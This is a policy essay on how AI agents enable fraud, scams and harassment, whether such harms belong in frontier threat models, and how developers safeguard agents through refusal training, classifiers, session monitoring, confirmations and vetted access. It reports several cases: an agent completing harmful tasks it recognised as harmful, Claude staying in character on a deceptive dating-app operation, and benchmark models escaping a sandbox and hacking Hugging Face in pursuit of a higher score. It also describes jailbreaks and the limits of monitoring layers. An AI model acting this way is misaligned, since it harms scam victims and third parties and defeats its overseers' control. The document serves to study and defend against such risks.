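The study's most useful finding for evaluators is that GUI-Owl carried out almost all of the harmful instructions it was given as tasks, even though it recognised more than two-thirds of them as harmful when asked. A developer that tests a model's judgement only by asking it questions could badly overestimate how often it will refuse to act.

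For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails and sent one to three to each of 108 older volunteers in California. Meta's chatbot wrote one without objecting, although the request stated its malicious purpose, and the email persuaded some recipients to click. The study tested only the opening message, which a chatbot could already write in 2023.

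### Scams that AI companies have found

Anthropic found a much larger operation in April 2026. An app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users.

That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. A person sending one message a minute for 12 hours would send 720, so the studio would have needed more than 230 people to match Claude's output.

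The studio still recruited gig workers for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls and following users back on social media. It mixed them into the same feed as the personas, at a ratio of about one real person to three personas. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to tap. Users paid for extra messages and matches, but Anthropic does not report how much they spent. The case is therefore better evidence of how far agents can scale a deception than of how much harm it did.

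No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of these conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

OpenAI's cases mostly involve criminal organisations that use AI for parts of the work. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men with advertisements for a fake dating agency. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them and sent them to Telegram, where human operators and automated software took over. The scammers then demanded payment for a series of "missions". They also had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim at the end of the scam, much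 as the extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 case had Claude work out what each company could pay.

OpenAI thinks this network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. A second network approached people who had already lost money to a scam, posed as lawyers who could recover it, and charged them fees. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described another Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its managers also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could judge this only from the scammers' own messages.

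### What people lose to fraud

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, mostly from fraud. The Federal Trade Commission's total for fraud that year was $12.5 billion. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added, and both leave out unreported losses.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites an industry forecast that scams in which victims are tricked into sending a payment themselves will cost $7.6 billion by 2028 across six countries, including the United States, Britain and India. According to a figure cited by Gressel and colleagues, scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts have laundered more than $75 billion in four years.

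These figures don't separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. They show how large the problem is, and so how much even a modest improvement in scammers' productivity could cost.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for kinds of capability that meet five criteria. The table's last column applies these criteria to fraud by agents, which OpenAI has not done publicly.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does fraud by agents meet it? |
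|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable way for frontier AI to cause severe harm | Yes for large losses, doubtful for "severe" ones |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably not |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools could not produce at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Not for large syndicates, perhaps for small groups |
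| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can put right | Not for society as a whole |

Severity is the largest obstacle to including fraud in frontier threat models. If agents increased the losses reported to the FBI by half, they would add about $8 billion a year. OpenAI's bar is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least $200 billion, or roughly 24 times as much. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. It bans the use of its products for fraud regardless of any threshold.

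It is less clear whether fraud meets the "net new" criterion. Criminal syndicates already run romance-baiting on an industrial scale with trafficked workers, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that criminals were adding AI to their existing routines rather than inventing new ones. But the criterion also depends on whether the *same actor* could have done it without AI. Agents only make a syndicate with 300 staff more efficient, but a group of five that could use them to maintain thousands of false identities would be doing something new.

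Fraud also fails the last criterion if the harm is judged for society as a whole, because losses build up over months and banks, platforms and the police have time to respond. For a person who has lost their savings, the harm may well be irremediable. OpenAI does not say whose point of view counts, but the criterion only works as a filter if it means society's, since almost any serious crime is irreversible for somebody.

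### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a persuasion category that might have covered some fraud, scams and harassment. A model would reach the top level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version of the framework removed the category and did not keep it as a research topic.

OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Most of this concerns politics, and only the investigations do much about fraud.

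Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was treating persuasion as a mundane, reversible problem when it might not stay one. He accepted that it is reasonable to leave out harms that people can deal with after they begin, but argued that persuasion might be hard to stop because the people it had persuaded would not want to stop it. He also thought that a company should measure a danger long before it becomes serious.

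Romance scams show his mechanism on a small scale, because a victim who trusts the scammer may ignore warnings from the bank. However, his main concern was a model that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything, and fraud doesn't require one. Scammers use the hook stage to discard people who seem hard to persuade. An ordinarily persuasive model that can talk to 25,000 people will find some who are lonely, trusting and well off. Agents mainly add labour to fraud, so the old persuasion threshold would have missed most of their contribution.

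OpenAI later brought back part of the subject under the name "harmful manipulation", a category in its Frontier Governance Framework that it describes as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. That description could easily cover a romance scam, but all of the examples are political: influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

The category also has no working threshold. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, whose success depends heavily on who spreads the message. OpenAI's February 2026 cases support this, since posts from the same AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none. The argument is less persuasive for scams, because researchers can test before release how well an agent keeps up a false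 identity.

### The case for including fraud

OpenAI already counts many small harms together when the crime is hacking. Its High threshold for cybersecurity reflects the worry that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks, and the worry about fraud is almost identical. It is hard to see why 10,000 automated break-ins should count towards a threshold when 10,000 automated scams don't, unless the scams do much less damage.

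Staffing at one scam company in Myanmar gives a rough idea of how large that increase in volume might be. Of its roughly 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and line stages. If agents took over those stages, about 40 people could run the same business, or the company could keep spending the same amount and reach many more victims.

But the number of victims would not necessarily grow as fast as the number of conversations. Insiders agreed that syndicates trusted only their most skilled people with taking the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect that to continue. Those specialists would then limit the number of victims, just as an extortionist's own time can limit how many ransoms he negotiates. Automation could also reduce the demand for trafficked workers, a benefit that a count of financial losses would not include.

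Another reason to track fraud is that it may give early warning of what agents can do elsewhere. Scammers can try unreliable agents because they lose almost nothing when a conversation fails, while terrorists and spies have more reason to wait for dependable ones. The skills used in scams are also useful in other attacks, so a developer that measured how well its agents ran scams would learn something about their long-range autonomy, which OpenAI takes to include deceiving people when an attack requires it.

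This warning would be imperfect. Syndicates with cheap forced labour may be slow to adopt agents, so a year with few agent-run scams would not show that agents were incapable of running them. And Anthropic noticed the dating-app studio only after it had reached tens of thousands of people.

### Is half a million scams one incident?

California's SB 53 covers theft by deception, but its $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, as does the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A scam that takes $2,000 from each victim would need 500,000 victims to reach $1 billion.

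If each victim counts as a separate incident, no scam will come close to $1 billion in losses. Counting each operator's campaign as one incident narrows the gap only a little. If 1% of the 25,000 people the dating-app studio reached in two weeks had lost $2,000 each, the losses would be $500,000. At that rate, they would total $13 million a year and take about 77 years to reach $1 billion.

The more each victim loses, the fewer victims are needed to reach $1 billion in total losses. Gressel and colleagues report that romance-baiting victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 each, 20,000 victims would be enough, and one large syndicate could conceivably defraud that many.

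The total could also reach $1 billion if it included everything criminals did with one model. Seventy-seven operations the size of the invented one would reach that total in a year. Few people would call the work of 77 unrelated gangs an "incident", but there is a case for counting it together when their crimes share a cause. If the gangs all used the same free scam kit, or the same trick for getting past one developer's safeguards, fixing that one problem might stop many of them. Insurers sometimes treat losses with a common cause as a single event.

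Unlike a law that requires companies to report incidents, a threat model doesn't need an event with a date. For fraud, estimating how much a model adds to losses each year would make more sense than arguing about where one incident ends and the next begins. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this approach because its definition of severe harm doesn't specify that the harm must come from a single incident, though its dollar figure is far higher.

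### Harassment

Annual losses would measure almost none of the harm from harassment. A campaign that drives one journalist out of work and into hiding may cause a few thousand dollars in losses and no deaths. It might count as a "grave injury" if that phrase covers psychological harm, but OpenAI's definition would still require thousands of victims.

Agents could make such campaigns much easier to sustain. At GUI-Owl's pace, an agent on one phone could attempt nearly 1,500 tasks a day and complete more than 1,100. A platform would probably suspend an account this active, but a determined harasser could use several accounts and space out the messages. The individual actions may also look innocent. Sun and colleagues point out that reporting a post is normal behaviour, and becomes an attack only when someone does it repeatedly to silence a person.

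State campaigns show how much labour large-scale harassment takes without agents. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help editing reports on a programme to silence critics at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded from the reports that the programme involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff filed abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents and impersonated US officials. Anthropic found a separate operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that planned mass reporting and bot attacks against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. Claude helped with much of the planning but refused to create fake personas on a large scale.

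Neither case shows an agent carrying out the harassment. But if agents could do the work of those hundreds of staff, an abusive former partner could run a campaign that now requires a government department. A developer could test for this with a consenting volunteer or a simulated victim, measuring how long an agent keeps pursuing one person without new instructions and whether it finds them again after they block it.

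### Three ways to handle them

Some public bodies already study these crimes alongside weapons and hacking. When the British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images under malicious use. It finds the harms well documented but has little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Neither the institute nor the report decides whether a company may release a model, so both can include a risk without setting a threshold for it.

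A developer has to choose what follows from including it:

| Option | What the developer would do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Hold back a model that is too good at fraud or harassment until it has strong safeguards | Protection comes before release | Ordinary social skills could trigger it |
| A second tier | Set lower thresholds that require testing and closer monitoring but don't block a release | Tracks growing scale before losses become enormous | Someone has to design and justify the thresholds |
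| Platform enforcement | Ban abusive accounts and share leads with other companies | Responds to what people actually do | Usually starts after people have been harmed |

Fully including fraud, scams and harassment in frontier threat models goes too far. Volunteers in the WhatsApp trial liked the agent because it was cheerful and listened well, and a developer can't sensibly withhold a model for those qualities. Treating fraud like a biological weapon would also take attention away from the dangers that the strictest rules exist to address.

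Enforcement alone is too weak, even though it caught every company-reported case described here. It depends on someone noticing the misuse, and OpenAI began investigating the July network only after a lead from WhatsApp. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. A developer also can't ban anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

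A second tier seems the best fit. OpenAI's old low and medium levels did something similar, and Mowshowitz regretted losing them because they helped outsiders compare models that were not yet dangerous. For fraud, the threshold could be the number of convincing long conversations that one unskilled operator can run at once. A developer could repeat the WhatsApp trial with each major model, use experienced salespeople as the human partners, and record how much operator time each conversation took.

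## Safeguards when the model acts as well as answers

Refusing harmful questions is a sensible safeguard when the answer itself is the danger. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the developer can judge the request mostly from the question, and a refusal keeps the chatbot from helping. Refusal works much less well when an AI agent carries out an attack in steps that each look like ordinary work. Whether the work is harmful then depends on the sequence of steps, whose systems they affect and whether anyone with authority agreed to them.

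### The same break-in, with and without permission

Companies pay security specialists to attack them in penetration tests, under a contract that lists the systems they may attack. The testers look for a weak point, get into the network, move from machine to machine and show that they could have reached, say, the customer records. They then give the client a report. An extortionist takes much the same steps without such a contract, but copies the records and sends a demand.

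A model that refuses every step of a break-in is useless to the testers, and one that helps anyone who mentions a contract is useful to both sides. In an account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that what separates the two cases is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company sorts security requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
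|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, copying stolen data off its owner's machines | Block, although defenders do some of this too |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction to be safe |
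| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Authorised penetration testing is in the second row, so by default Anthropic blocks legitimate testers as well as extortionists. The rule is blunt because the wording of a request can't establish who has permission.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training acts on the model itself, which receives the operator's instructions and its tools' output and can stop at any step. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models refuse harmful tasks as well as harmful questions. It gives models simulated tools and 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Leading models of the time often complied even without a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Simple jailbreaks made them comply more often,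 and the jailbroken models could still carry out the tasks.

Those models are long out of date, and developers have since put more training into this. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was teaching its models to refuse or "safely respond" to requests that could enable computer crime, according to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*. But in the 2026 phone experiments by Sun and colleagues, five newer models still completed more than two-thirds of the harmful tasks on average.

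AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can refuse a harmful task presented as legitimate work. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025, for example, told it that he was doing authorised security testing. A model usually can't check such a claim from inside the conversation. Training it to be more suspicious will stop some criminals, but it will also stop more of the people who are telling the truth.

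### Classifiers on requests and tool calls

A classifier runs alongside the model and can block a request, a reply or a tool call before it takes effect. OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 treats this kind of blocking as one of four layers of protection. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese press report, lists the others as alignment, security and sandboxing, and monitoring with a response. A separate classifier helps because an operator who has persuaded the model to comply still has to get past a program trained to look for particular actions.

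Anthropic changed its classifiers after studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Guru and colleagues report that the company's most capable models now have real-time blocks on activity such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. Anthropic is also extending its classifiers to the techniques that distinguished the most dangerous accounts. It had to choose these techniques carefully because the most common warning signs are poor indicators of risk. Users of 84.4% of the accounts had sought help with avoiding detection, but the lowest-risk users did so about as often as the highest-risk ones.

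Like a refusal, a block on a single request can miss harm that is spread across many requests. It might have let through every one of the small, legitimate-looking tasks that the GTG-1002 spies gave Claude.

It also stops people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes how Claude Code refused to continue and pointed him to an application form. Anthropic approved him a few days later. That delay is a nuisance for one researcher, but it could be much worse for a hospital's security team in the middle of an intrusion.

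Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find much of the rest. This rule therefore permits more as competitors' models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. That is sensible for any one flaw, since defenders gain from finding it, but a series of small relaxations could add up.

### Reviewing whole sessions and accounts

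To see a sequence, someone or something has to look at more than one step. OpenAI described a layered system for this on 29 October 2026, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the layers:

1. Cheap classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what they clear.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
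3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the available transcripts, and can run code to check the evidence.

Frontier training runs and OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, the most closely watched activity, go straight to the reviewing model without passing through the probes.

The layers exist largely because malicious sessions are rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a second reviewer checks these alarms with the same accuracy and makes independent mistakes, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, which is few enough for people to investigate. But the two layers together miss 19 attacks, while the classifier alone misses 10.

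Long attacks give reviewers more chances to catch them than short ones. If OpenAI samples each piece of activity independently, an attack of 40 pieces that all get past the probes has an 87% chance of at least one reaching the reviewing model, compared with 5% for a single request. The reviewing model still has to identify the activity as misuse.

Speed matters as well. For training and testing, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A pause after an hour could have interrupted the ShinyHunters-linked break-in, which took about three hours to go from one stolen credential to full control, but it would be too late for an agent that needs ten minutes.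 OpenAI set this target for its own research, which involves far fewer sessions than its customers run.

Anthropic is working on signals for the sequence of actions itself, such as an agent that runs many stages unattended or decides for itself where in a network to go next. But among the 832 accounts, users who had only the chat interface posed about as much risk, by Anthropic's scoring, as those with coding agents. A developer that reviewed agent sessions closely but not chats would therefore miss many dangerous users.

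Account reviews also stop at the company's edge, which is a problem when an attacker combines several companies' models, as with exploit_agent.

Monitoring costs money and reduces privacy. OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Connecting an agent to a mailbox may expose years of correspondence, including other people's letters, which is much more than a user reveals by asking a chatbot a question. The records that can expose a criminal operator also contain this correspondence.

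### Asking before the agent acts

Confirmation prompts, such as those in ChatGPT agent, ask the user to decide on one action at a time. Their main weakness is that people get tired of them. In *Default* mode, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks permission for anything beyond a restricted workspace, even a routine network call. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found that this frustrates users into choosing *Full Access* mode, where the environment enforces no rules (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

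OpenAI had a second agent review these actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, which is few enough questions to read properly. Trębacz and colleagues claim only that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions a person would want stopped, and one can't tell from the 99% approval rate whether it should have rejected more.

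Asking users to confirm a model's actions protects users who want protection, but a criminal would approve everything. Confirmation hinders a criminal only if it has to come from someone else, such as the owner of the system under attack.

### Identity checks and wider access for defenders

Vetted access tries to supply that missing authority. The developer blocks dangerous work by default and lifts some of the blocks for people who can show that they do it legitimately. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers:

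- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, with a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** covers testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

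An in-house testing team applying for the second tier must document its organisation's security programme and its own experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

The checks are much better at establishing who the user is than what the user is currently doing. A team confirms that it has permission to test when it applies, but the published requirements don't include a check by Anthropic that each later test is authorised. An approved tester could still betray a client or attack a system the client never listed. Anthropic partly addresses this risk by requiring members to let it retain their data, though some organisations can get an exemption for internal work.

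Anthropic also limits what a thief can do with an approved account by requiring members to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access to it within a week. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Safeguards also burden honest users with delays and paperwork. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but Red Team decisions are running late because of high demand. A smaller testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, which even an honest new firm can't provide. Approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked.

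OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, likewise gives vetted defenders more capable models. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (April 2026) contrasted Anthropic's tighter control with OpenAI's wish to equip defenders widely. The difference looks smaller now that Anthropic accepts individual bug hunters. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, argued that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm. That is a good argument for giving defenders better models, but it also implies that a lot of crime would continue even if access to the best model were restricted.

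### Banks, hosting firms and models run locally

This monitoring and vetting doesn't cover models that operators run on their own computers. OpenAI, like AISI, estimates that recent downloadable models are only a few months behind frontier models in hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). A developer's safeguards may therefore delay a patient criminal by months, giving defenders time to fix flaws.

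Other companies can intervene without knowing which model is involved. A hosting firm sees the traffic leaving a rented server, receives complaints about it and can switch the server off. A bank can delay a payment while it contacts the customer for confirmation. The criminal can't simply click through that step, although a deceived customer may approve the payment anyway.

These controls also have gaps. Hosting firms, like AI developers, have difficulty telling an authorised test from an attack, and some ignore complaints. In data extortion, a bank gets involved only after the files have been stolen, and it may not see the payment if the victim already holds cryptocurrency. Blocking the payment also does not stop the extortionist from publishing the files.

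AI companies have begun to set conditions for the firms that resell their models. From 20 November 2026, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need approval. The rule should make it easier to hold legitimate resellers responsible for their customers, though sellers of stolen access won't apply for approval.

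More than 100 companies and organisations, including cloud providers, network firms and banks, signed an open letter on cyber defence that OpenAI published in 2026. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* reports that the letter gives each group specific tasks. The letter is mostly about old weaknesses, such as unpatched software, poor authentication and excessive permissions. Fixing these works against an agent running on someone's own hardware as well as one that a developer is monitoring.

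### When nobody asked for the attack

All these safeguards must also handle cases where the person directing the agent meant no harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to see what they could do. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* explains that the models treated any obstacle to a higher score as a problem to solve. They broke in by combining previously unknown flaws with credentials that had leaked online.

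The Hugging Face attack resembles a penetration test gone wrong. OpenAI asked the models to do offensive work on systems it had authority over, and they extended the work to systems it had no authority over. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the attack "rogue" or a "loss of human control". She blamed a faulty reward in a task that the models had been directed to do and given the access to do. But California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, called it one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

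Each seems partly right. OpenAI asked for hacking, but not of that victim. The same mixture could arise in a crime. Suppose an extortionist sends an agent after one company, and the agent gets in by tampering with software that 500 other companies use. The extortionist has misused the agent and also lost control of it, and a threat model based on his intentions would list one victim instead of 501. He also has much less reason than OpenAI to stop the agent.

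Safeguards that depend on spotting a bad user don't help in such cases. OpenAI's own staff were running the test, so they would have passed an identity check. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes to find weaknesses. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies on containment and monitoring. It gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

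Monitoring carries over best to models that act, because it tracks what the agent does. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind. A live incident on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, though monitoring had not stopped the model from getting out.

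Someone has to be able to stop the model. OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and frontier research runs also stop if Control Room fails. An extortionist who builds their own scaffold is unlikely to have anything similar.

Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts covers harm that the user did not intend. Guru and colleagues add separate scores for the user, the model's contribution and the impact, whereas a traditional risk formula multiplies its factors. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplying by an intent of zero would give a risk of zero, even though the exploit would be as dangerous as one made deliberately.
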